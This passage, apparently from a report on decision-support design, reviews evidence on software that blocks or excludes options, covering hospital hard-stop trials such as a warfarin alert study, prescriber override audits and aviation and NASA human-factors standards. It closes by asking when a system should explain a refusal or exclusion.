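The benefit did not appear in the second experiment. Eight pilots and eight students used a side-view display to avoid terrain and other aircraft, and half of them could see the physical limits and the safety margins separately. This half did not keep further from the terrain than the others, although their flight paths varied less. Comans attributes the result to too little training, unsuitable scenarios and too few participants. These explanations are reasonable, but Comans proposed them after the experiment and they still need testing.

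Participants in Zou's experiment also reacted differently from one another to the visible limits. Some reduced the distance between drones and crewed aircraft to save time, while others increased it. Only one of the 128 runs ended with a drone less than 1 km from a crewed aircraft. The participant in that run had refused to order the drone to land because they wanted it to complete its delivery.

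None of these experiments compared people who could see a physical limit with people who could not, so none tested the objection directly. Such a comparison would also need to include how often each group crossed the limit, because people who have to guess where the limit is may stay further from it on average and still cross it more often.

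## Blocked orders in hospitals: trials and audits

In hospitals, unlike in the simulator studies, software blocks real orders from working professionals. A doctor using an order-entry system selects a patient, a drug and a dose. The software checks the order against rules from sources such as package inserts and clinical guidelines, using the patient's recorded age, allergies and other drugs. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears before the pharmacy receives the order.

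| Level | What the prescriber can do |
|---|---|
| Passive alert | Carry on without responding |
| Soft stop | Carry on after acknowledging the alert, often with a reason |
| Hard stop | Carry on only if someone else, such as a pharmacist, lifts the block, or not at all |
| Removed option | Nothing, because the order is no longer on the menu |

Researchers use "hard stop" loosely. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found studies applying the term both to restrictive blocks and to pop-ups that only needed a click.

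### The warfarin trial

Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it. Brian Strom and colleagues therefore tested a stronger measure in a randomized trial, published in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*.

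The trial began in August 2006 at two Philadelphia hospitals. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, either to a new alert or to the usual phone call. The alert was a pop-up window with a message that the system could not process the order because of a significant potential drug interaction. The message described combining warfarin with the antibiotic TMP/Sulfa as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need for the TMP/Sulfa". A clinician ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic so that the warfarin order could go through. A clinician whose patient urgently needed the antibiotic was to contact the pharmacy.

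Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it, but only in deliberately inconvenient ways. They could phone the pharmacist or indicate in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection. They used the second option for only seven alerts.

The text was a better explanation than a bare refusal because it named the conflict, a remedy and someone who could lift the block. But it gave no alternative antibiotic and nothing about the particular patient. It also did not say what to do if the patient needed to start warfarin and could not stop the antibiotic, although the clinician could still have phoned to ask for the block to be lifted.

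The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%). In the control group, it happened after 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered the alert (13.5%). The share of reorders was therefore about half as large with the alert, at 42.8% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians with the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

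The ten-minute cut-off could have made the control group look worse than it was, because a pharmacist's call could easily come later. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* reports that 78 of the 83 reorders in the alert group were for warfarin. Some of those clinicians may have stopped the antibiotic first, as instructed, and then re-entered the warfarin. More seriously, the trial counted it as a success when a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

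This did happen. Monthly monitoring found four patients in the alert group whose treatment had suffered:

- One waited three days for the antibiotic.
- One, who was critically ill, did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two got their warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Even so, the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial in February 2007, after six months. The board had at first questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work.

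The trial included nearly 2,000 clinicians, but the alerts in that group involved only 52 patients. The delays affected four of them, or about one in 13. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it is unclear whether the alert did more good than harm. Everyone in the alert group saw the same text, so the trial can't show whether better wording would have avoided the delays. Afterwards the hospitals relied on the pharmacist's call. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and Strom said giving both was sometimes warranted.

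### How much the block adds

A second trial suggests that the block mattered more than the interruption. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a commercial one that they could ignore. The trial dealt with warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians responded as desired to 25% of the alerts that required an answer and 28% of those that did not. The drugs differed from those in the first trial, so the two trials are only roughly comparable.

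Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Measures of the care process, such as whether doctors ordered the right test, improved in 88% of the studies that reported them, and outcomes improved in 79%. (TechTarget's summary of the review, *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, reverses these figures.) Only four studies compared hard stops with soft ones. Hard stops did better in three, but none of the four compared how many patients were harmed.

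The review also found that people worked around the blocks. Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found poor acceptance. In one, doctors avoided a note template because it required them to state the purpose of chemotherapy before continuing. In another, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the alert threshold. An operator who knows the reason for a block also knows which number to falsify, which is a reason to take the number from a sensor or laboratory where possible.

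*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an audit of a year of prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. It covers all three levels of alert. The software flagged 123,914 prescriptions.

| Alert | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
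| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The last figure is high almost by definition, since the system was not supposed to issue those prescriptions unrevised. The gap between reminders and warnings is more interesting, but the hospital did not assign the levels at random. Most dosage problems produced warnings, while prescriptions that did not fit the diagnosis usually produced reminders. A doctor can correct a dose by changing a number, but may have to give up a drug that doesn't fit the diagnosis. Doctors might therefore have revised dosage problems more often than diagnosis mismatches even if every alert had been a reminder.

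Getting doctors to change an order is also easier than showing that the change helps patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that nearly all reported better prescribing, and that most of those measuring patient outcomes reported a benefit there too. But after one hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic use around heart surgery, surgical wound infections rose. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) looked only at drug interaction alerts and found little high-quality research and no significant improvement in the outcomes that matter to patients. The warfarin alert is a drug interaction alert, so its effect on orders is weak evidence of its effect on bleeding.

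### Changing what the alert contains

One obvious improvement is to put the patient's own test results in the alert. *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (Pharmacy Times, 2013) discusses the results of a trial that did this with 1,029 outpatient physicians, for drug combinations that raise potassium in the blood, sometimes to fatal levels. Half of the physicians saw the usual alert, and the other half also saw the patient's latest potassium level and a measure of kidney function.

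For high-risk patients, physicians followed 15.3% of the alerts with test results and 16.8% of those without, a difference that could easily be chance. For other patients, they followed significantly fewer of the alerts with results (14.6%) than of those without (18.6%). This lower rate may be appropriate, because a normal potassium level is a sound reason to go ahead.

The first finding is harder to excuse because some patients developed complications. The researchers checked the records of the ten patients who had the highest potassium levels and received the drugs anyway. Four developed dangerously high potassium, and two of those needed hospital treatment. The trial may have missed some sensible responses, since it did not count physicians who lowered a dose or ordered extra blood tests. Pharmacists writing in Pharmacy Times suggest that the alert looked too routine, and that naming the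 possible outcome might have worked better than giving only a laboratory value.

A much larger set of trials, called INSPIRE, gave doctors a patient-specific reason and had better results. Doctors often give pneumonia patients extended-spectrum antibiotics in case the bacteria are resistant to the standard ones. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2024) tested a prompt in 59 American hospitals. The prompt appeared only when a model estimated the patient's risk of a resistant infection at below 10%. It recommended a standard antibiotic, which the doctor could switch to with one click or decline.

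Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics in the first three days fell by 28.4% compared with hospitals without the prompt. Patients did not stay significantly longer or move to intensive care significantly sooner. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported reductions of 17% to 35% across four types of infection in *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds*. In *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, Gohil, Avery and colleagues (2026) found reductions of 17% to 27% among cancer patients, whose doctors have more reason to distrust a general rule.

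So software can change many orders without blocking any. It is unclear how much of this effect came from the stated risk, because the hospitals with prompts also received extra education, monthly coaching calls and reports on individual doctors' prescribing.

An earlier trial in 47 primary care practices tested such measures separately to reduce unnecessary antibiotics for coughs, colds and similar infections. The American Academy of Family Physicians reports that offering alternative treatments on the order screen had no significant effect. Asking clinicians to write a justification in the patient's record reduced inappropriate prescribing by 7.0 percentage points more than in the control group, and emails comparing clinicians with their peers reduced it by 5.2 points more. A year after the measures ended, only the peer comparison still had an effect, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison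 may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*.

This makes it plausible that the feedback contributed to INSPIRE's results, but it doesn't show that alternatives are useless. The primary care trial suggested treatments other than antibiotics to clinicians who wanted to prescribe one, whereas INSPIRE offered a different antibiotic, a much smaller change from what they wanted. Similarly, for a captain who wants Dunmore, Corran is a better suggestion than circling for an hour.

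None of these trials blocked the same order for two groups and gave only one group the reason, so they don't show how much giving a reason helps once the software blocks an order.

### What override records show

Prescribers override most of the alerts they can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, puts the share at roughly 90% to 95%. One cause it lists is that some alerts do not make clear why they appeared. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a 2026 audit of 101,492 drug allergy alerts, prescribers overrode 98.9%. Patients with alerts had an average of 11 each. Even when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts.

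Someone has to check individual cases to find out whether the alerts or the prescribers were wrong, because an override rate cannot show this. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of high severity, and judged the content of 17.3% to be inappropriate. Some of these warned about potassium in products that contain very little of it. The pharmacists judged the content of the other 82.7% to be appropriate, but such alerts can still be irrelevant to a particular patient.

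The Shanghai records come closer to measuring that. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription that had triggered a warning, the system sent it to a pharmacist if one was online. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 of these prescriptions and sided with the doctor on 868, or 80%. Doctors had chosen to contest these warnings, so the software was probably right more often across all its warnings than in these cases. Pharmacists also had only 30 seconds to rule before the system issued the prescription without them.

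Similar figures for hard stops are scarce. If nobody can override a block, there are no overrides to audit, and a patient who needed the blocked drug appears in the log as a success. The original order may also be missing from the record. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a 2024 pilot trial, found that when a clinician changed an order because of an alert, the record kept only the final version. The researchers had to redesign the data capture to recover the original order. A diversion aid would also need to store the captain's request for Dunmore as well as the landing at Corran.

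The reasons clinicians enter are often weak evidence. In the allergy audit, three stock phrases accounted for 87% of them. The most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which seems to belong to a different kind of alert. A blood pressure alert described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) offered choices such as "will discuss with patient", which records what the doctor intends to do but doesn't help anyone decide whether the alert was wrong.

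In Shanghai, doctors could get a flagged prescription issued by giving almost any reason. The system issued 97% of the prescriptions with a documented reason, and pharmacists reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions. Pharmacists disapproved of 220, but doctors overruled them on 60, and nearly all of those 60 were issued. Asking for a reason may still make doctors reconsider, as it seems to have done in primary care. Hospitals that want to learn from the answers need to offer choices that identify a fault, such as "allergy record is wrong" or "patient has taken this drug safely before", and have someone follow them up.

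Override records also cannot show when a rule fails to produce an alert. The Shanghai order-entry system filled in a default dose of 2 for a nasal spray, meaning two sprays in each nostril, the correct dose for adults. The checking software interpreted the 2 as the total for both nostrils, the correct dose for children aged 3 to 11. Doctors who left the default unchanged for a child therefore prescribed double the correct dose, and no alert appeared. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. Displaying the dose as the software interpreted it ("2 sprays in total, 1 per nostril") might have exposed the mistake earlier.

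### Beyond the hospital

Hospital software mostly blocks orders because of a rule or a prediction, rather than because they are impossible to carry out. A patient can be given warfarin and the antibiotic together, and sometimes should be. The hospital evidence therefore applies much more to Dunmore's curfew or a forecast crosswind than to Dunmore's distance.

A doctor can usually spare a few minutes to phone the pharmacy, but a crew in the last seconds of a landing has no time for such a call. However, a missing drug can go unnoticed for days, while a crew will not forget that it needs somewhere to land. The delays in the warfarin trial are more like those that could occur in satellite scheduling or production planning, where a blocked order may sit in a queue that nobody checks.

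About 95% of the clinicians in the warfarin trial were trainees, who may give way to a block more readily than an experienced captain would. The clinicians also worked with systems that constantly produced alerts. A crew that rarely diverts has had less chance to get used to dismissing warnings, but also less practice at getting a mistaken block lifted.

A doctor who meets a hard stop also knows that the system has refused something, whereas a captain may not notice that an airport is missing. The nearest hospital equivalent to the missing airport is a laboratory test removed from the order menu. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of such removals. In all three, doctors ordered fewer tests and costs fell, but savings are not a measure of whether any patient went without a test they needed.

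## What standards and design guides require

None of the hospital trials isolated the effect of giving a reason for a block, so designers have little direct evidence about what an aid should tell its operator. Official standards and professional guides do give them rules, in which "shall" usually marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

NASA (2026) sets requirements for crewed spacecraft, including their decision aids. The guide by McDermott and colleagues, which includes the Advanced IMPACT evaluation, lists general requirements for engineers to adapt to their own systems. *Human Factors Design Standard* (Ahlstrom, 2016) compiles rules for the air traffic and technical systems of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)* (Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz, 2021) proposes a new automation chapter for that standard,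 but the chapter is not official policy.

| | Reasons | Limits of the aid | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | "explanations and rationales, and consequences of potential actions" | A notice when a problem is "beyond the aid's capability" | The operator can "safely override and shut down" the system |
| McDermott and colleagues | Insight into how the system made its recommendations | The actions it "can and cannot accomplish" | The operator can exceed normal limits when they judge it necessary |
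| Cardosi and colleagues | "a rationale for the recommendation" | An alert when a problem is "beyond its capability" | The operator can work in "out-of-tolerance conditions" when they need to |

### Applying the rules to Dunmore

NASA's phrase "potential actions" could include landing at an airport that the aid has ruled out. But NASA says the rule exists because operators need to understand why the system is recommending actions. A designer who explained why the aid chose Ashby, Brill and Corran could therefore claim to have met the requirement without mentioning Dunmore. NASA added the rule in 2023 and has not materially changed it since.

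The rule about an aid's capability covers some missing options. NASA wants operators to know when an aid lacks information or has reached the limits of its design, so that they can supply the information or try something else, such as calling the ground. An aid that followed this rule would tell the captain that it could not assess Dunmore without a current weather report. It would not have to mention Dunmore if the aircraft had too little fuel to get there, because the aid is capable of calculating range.

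McDermott and colleagues come closest to a rule about excluded options by requiring the system to communicate what it cannot do. Showing the option "Dunmore" in gray, with no reason, would arguably meet that requirement. Two of their examples are more helpful than the rules they illustrate, because both give the user a reason. In one, an automated telescope closes its dome and tells the user that the wind is high and likely to stay high. In the other, a driverless vehicle warns that a missing bridge will keep it from reaching its target on time.

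McDermott and colleagues also require the system to notify users of information it did not consider. Their example is a cockpit assistant that recommends a flight path and notifies the pilot that it did not consider the wind. Such notices would help the captain judge exclusions as well as recommendations. But a general notice may not be enough, because the pilots who followed the aid to Hanover in the simulator study had received one. A notice beside the airport, such as "traffic not considered", might have worked better.

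The draft by Cardosi and colleagues recommends that decision aids reduce the number of options so that users can focus on the most viable ones, which would make exclusions more common. It partly makes up for this by also recommending that designers tell users what information the aid uses and how it selects and ranks solutions. The captain could then learn that the aid shows only three airports and searches only within 200 miles, but would still have to work out which of these limits had removed Dunmore.

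The draft also recommends a short explanation that the user can expand, like the layered answer about the curfew and the fuel reserve. It suggests that a rationale might cover what information the aid used or whether any required information was unavailable. If the aid can't show its limitations on screen, the draft advises teaching users about them in training. Training would work for a fixed limit such as the 200-mile filter, but not for tonight's missing weather report.

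The *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (Zingale and Woroch, 2019) recommends separating recommended options from the rest, for example in different sections of a table. An outranked option such as Dunmore would then stay on the screen. The handbook also recommends letting users see on request which factors led to a recommendation. A controller who knew that a recommendation was based only on weather and arrival time, for instance, could choose differently after hearing that a runway had closed.

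None of these rules explicitly requires an aid to explain the absence of each option the operator expected. Designers could write such a rule themselves: "When the operator selects an unavailable option, the aid shall state whether it is infeasible, forbidden, outranked or not assessed, and shall list every condition that must change to make it available." An engineer could test this rule by running the aid on problems with known obstacles. A requirement to "provide explanations" is much harder to test because it does not specify what needs explaining.

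### Who has the final say

McDermott and colleagues state that automation shall not prevent or hinder operators from exceeding normal limits when they consider it necessary. This requirement could allow a crew to land at Dunmore after the curfew or use part of the fuel reserve in an emergency. It would not help if Dunmore were out of range.

The rule, applied literally, would also have let the Warsaw pilots open the spoilers whenever they thought it necessary, including by mistake in the air. In an earlier edition of its standard, from 2003, the FAA advised that automation should not be able to veto a user's action and leave no way to override it, unless "there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". It also warned that problems can occur when a user can choose only from the automation's options and none fits the situation.

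NASA also exempts cases that develop too fast for a person to intervene successfully. It restricts how far operators may change a system's settings, because some changes would be unsafe. McDermott and colleagues advise designers to consider giving automation the final authority over some time-critical decisions. This advice seems to conflict with their rule about exceeding limits. They acknowledge that their requirements may contradict one another, since no single system is meant to meet them all.

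The designer therefore has to decide, for each limit, whether operators can override it. If they can, they need to know which limit it is and what could happen if they exceed it. If they can't, they need to know that so they don't waste time trying. The override rules do not mention this information, so an aid could satisfy them by giving the captain a button marked "Override" without naming the limit it removes.

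A 2013 FAA certification rule for large aircraft added design requirements intended to minimise flight crews' errors and help crews detect and manage those that still happen. Choosing an airport that the aircraft lacks the fuel to reach is such an error, so a manufacturer has reason to display a warning. The rule does not specifically require a system to explain why an airport is missing from a list.

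### The research behind the rules

McDermott and colleagues cite sources for most of their requirements. The rule about what a system can and cannot accomplish comes from a 2014 conference paper by Joe and colleagues on identifying requirements for teamwork between people and automation. The rule about information left out of a solution comes from a 2016 book chapter by Roth and colleagues on designing planning systems. The rule about exceeding normal limits comes from a 1997 work by Charles Billings on aviation automation. These citations don't establish that anyone tested the rules on operators.

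Some requirements have no citation, including those to show users when the system last updated its information and to tell them what assumptions its calculations make. Both are sensible for an aid that may exclude Dunmore because of an old forecast, but the lack of a citation is a reason to test them.

Similar rules in different documents may also have a common origin. Cardosi and colleagues credit several of their rules to NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on control-room interfaces, including those on giving a rationale, starting with a short explanation, and alerting the user when a problem is beyond the aid's capability. NASA's version of the last rule has nearly the same wording. If the rules share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each group of experts had arrived at them independently.

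Zingale and Woroch write that the amount of research on the design and use of such tools in aviation "is not extensive". They drew on published studies, earlier experiments with novices, and interviews with six traffic flow specialists. They advise showing which factors led to a recommendation, citing one study that links such transparency to trust and another that links it to better performance. Neither citation concerns reasons for excluding an option.

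In an experiment by Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, novices used a decision aid to reroute simulated flights. They performed better with one recommendation than with three when the aid was reliable, but better with three when it was less reliable. People who had learned when to expect errors coped better under a high workload. These results suggest that hiding the second and third choices is safer when the first is usually right, but they do not show whether people need to know why the aid left the others out.

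The handbook's reliability threshold also applies only to recommendations. Drawing partly on research into alerts, Zingale and Woroch advise offering a recommendation if it is at least 70% reliable. Applying the same threshold to exclusions would be risky, because if only 70% were correct, three in ten of the excluded airports would be usable and the captain might never find out.

These documents are good evidence of what experienced professionals think designers should do, but weak evidence that doing it improves decisions, especially when it concerns options the aid has excluded. Following them is still reasonable when a rule requires only a small addition, such as the age of a weather report. Designers have more reason to test a rule first if it would add a long explanation to a busy screen.

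### How often such rules appear

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much attention these subjects receive. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and research papers into 21 detailed categories, then tests the categories on another 448 requirements from 19 sources.

| Subject | First set (361) | Second set (448) |
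|---|---|---|
| Transparency of decisions | 23 | 23 |
| Limits of a decision aid | 3 | 0 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |

Transparency rules make up 5% to 6% of each set, and there are almost no rules about an aid's limits. Mavridou and colleagues see a gap in how designers specify what happens at the limits of normal operation, such as when a system fails, restarts or hands over control. This gap matters for excluded options because a system that cannot assess an option is working at the limit of what it can do.

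The counts do not show whether any of the 26 rules on transparency and limits in the first set requires giving a reason when a specific option is excluded. The categories are too broad, and the example Mavridou and colleagues give for each category is a NASA rule that does not explicitly require such a reason. The 14 sources include the MITRE guide and the FAA's 2016 standard, so the first set overlaps heavily with the documents already discussed.

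The counts call for caution for other reasons too. A single NASA rule can apply to every decision aid on a spacecraft, so three rules are not necessarily too few. The researchers also concentrated on robots and chose not to search for "human-machine teaming", which might have led them to more guidance on software that only gives advice. In the second set, only one of the 76 healthcare requirements concerned transparency of decisions. But the healthcare sources were three papers about robots and a medical crash cart, not standards for prescribing software, so this count does not show that hospitals neglect explanations.

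### Saying no and saying why

AI developers treat telling users that a system won't carry out a request as a separate duty from explaining why. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 tells Claude to let users know what it cannot help with, even if it does not say why, so they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, likewise asks models to be open about declining a request but does not always require them to give the reason.

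This distinction is useful for decision aids because a captain who knows that Dunmore is unavailable can look elsewhere or call someone, but needs the reason to check the decision and perhaps change it. Saying that an option is unavailable usually takes a word or two and reveals little, so there is rarely a good argument for hiding it from someone who asks. The reason can take longer to read and may reveal more.

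Several grounds could justify delaying or withholding a reason, but the system can usually still display something useful.

| Ground for holding back the reason | What the screen could still show |
|---|---|
| The crew has only seconds to act | "Engines at idle. Push levers forward." |
| The reason would reveal private information | "Room closed to visitors. Ask at the nurses' desk." |
| The details would help someone defeat a safeguard | "This order needs approval. Call the pharmacy." |
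| Another organisation's information is confidential | "Dunmore closed to this flight until 23:00. Call the operations centre." |
| The system does not know the reason | "Dunmore not assessed. Cause unknown." |

A lack of time justifies delaying an explanation, but not discarding it. NASA requires automated systems to record operational data and make it available to the crew and the ground, and a diversion aid could store its reasons in the same way. NASA also wants explanations that don't significantly disrupt the operator's task, which also supports giving a short message with more detail on request.

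How much security should count as a reason to withhold an explanation depends on who is asking. An AI assistant may be talking to a stranger who wants to cause harm, and naming the exact detail that triggered a refusal could help that person rephrase the request. A pilot or doctor normally wants the same safe outcome as the people who wrote the rule. They may still enter false data to get round a block they think is mistaken, but hiding the reason is a poor safeguard because they may guess the rule.

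Usually only part of an explanation is confidential. Suppose police have closed Dunmore airport because of a threat they don't want to make public. The crew still needs to know that the airport is closed, for how long, and whom to call in an emergency. The aid can provide all of this without mentioning the threat, which the crew doesn't need to know about.

In a few cases, even saying that an option is unavailable reveals too much. A planner who learns that flights are banned over a particular valley may infer that something secret is there. But operators who don't know about the ban might fly into the area, so the people responsible for the ban have to weigh secrecy against that danger.

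None of these grounds justifies giving a false reason. If the aid displayed "out of range" to conceal the police operation, the captain would believe the jet could not reach Dunmore. If an engine then caught fire, the crew might fly past a usable runway without asking anyone to open it.
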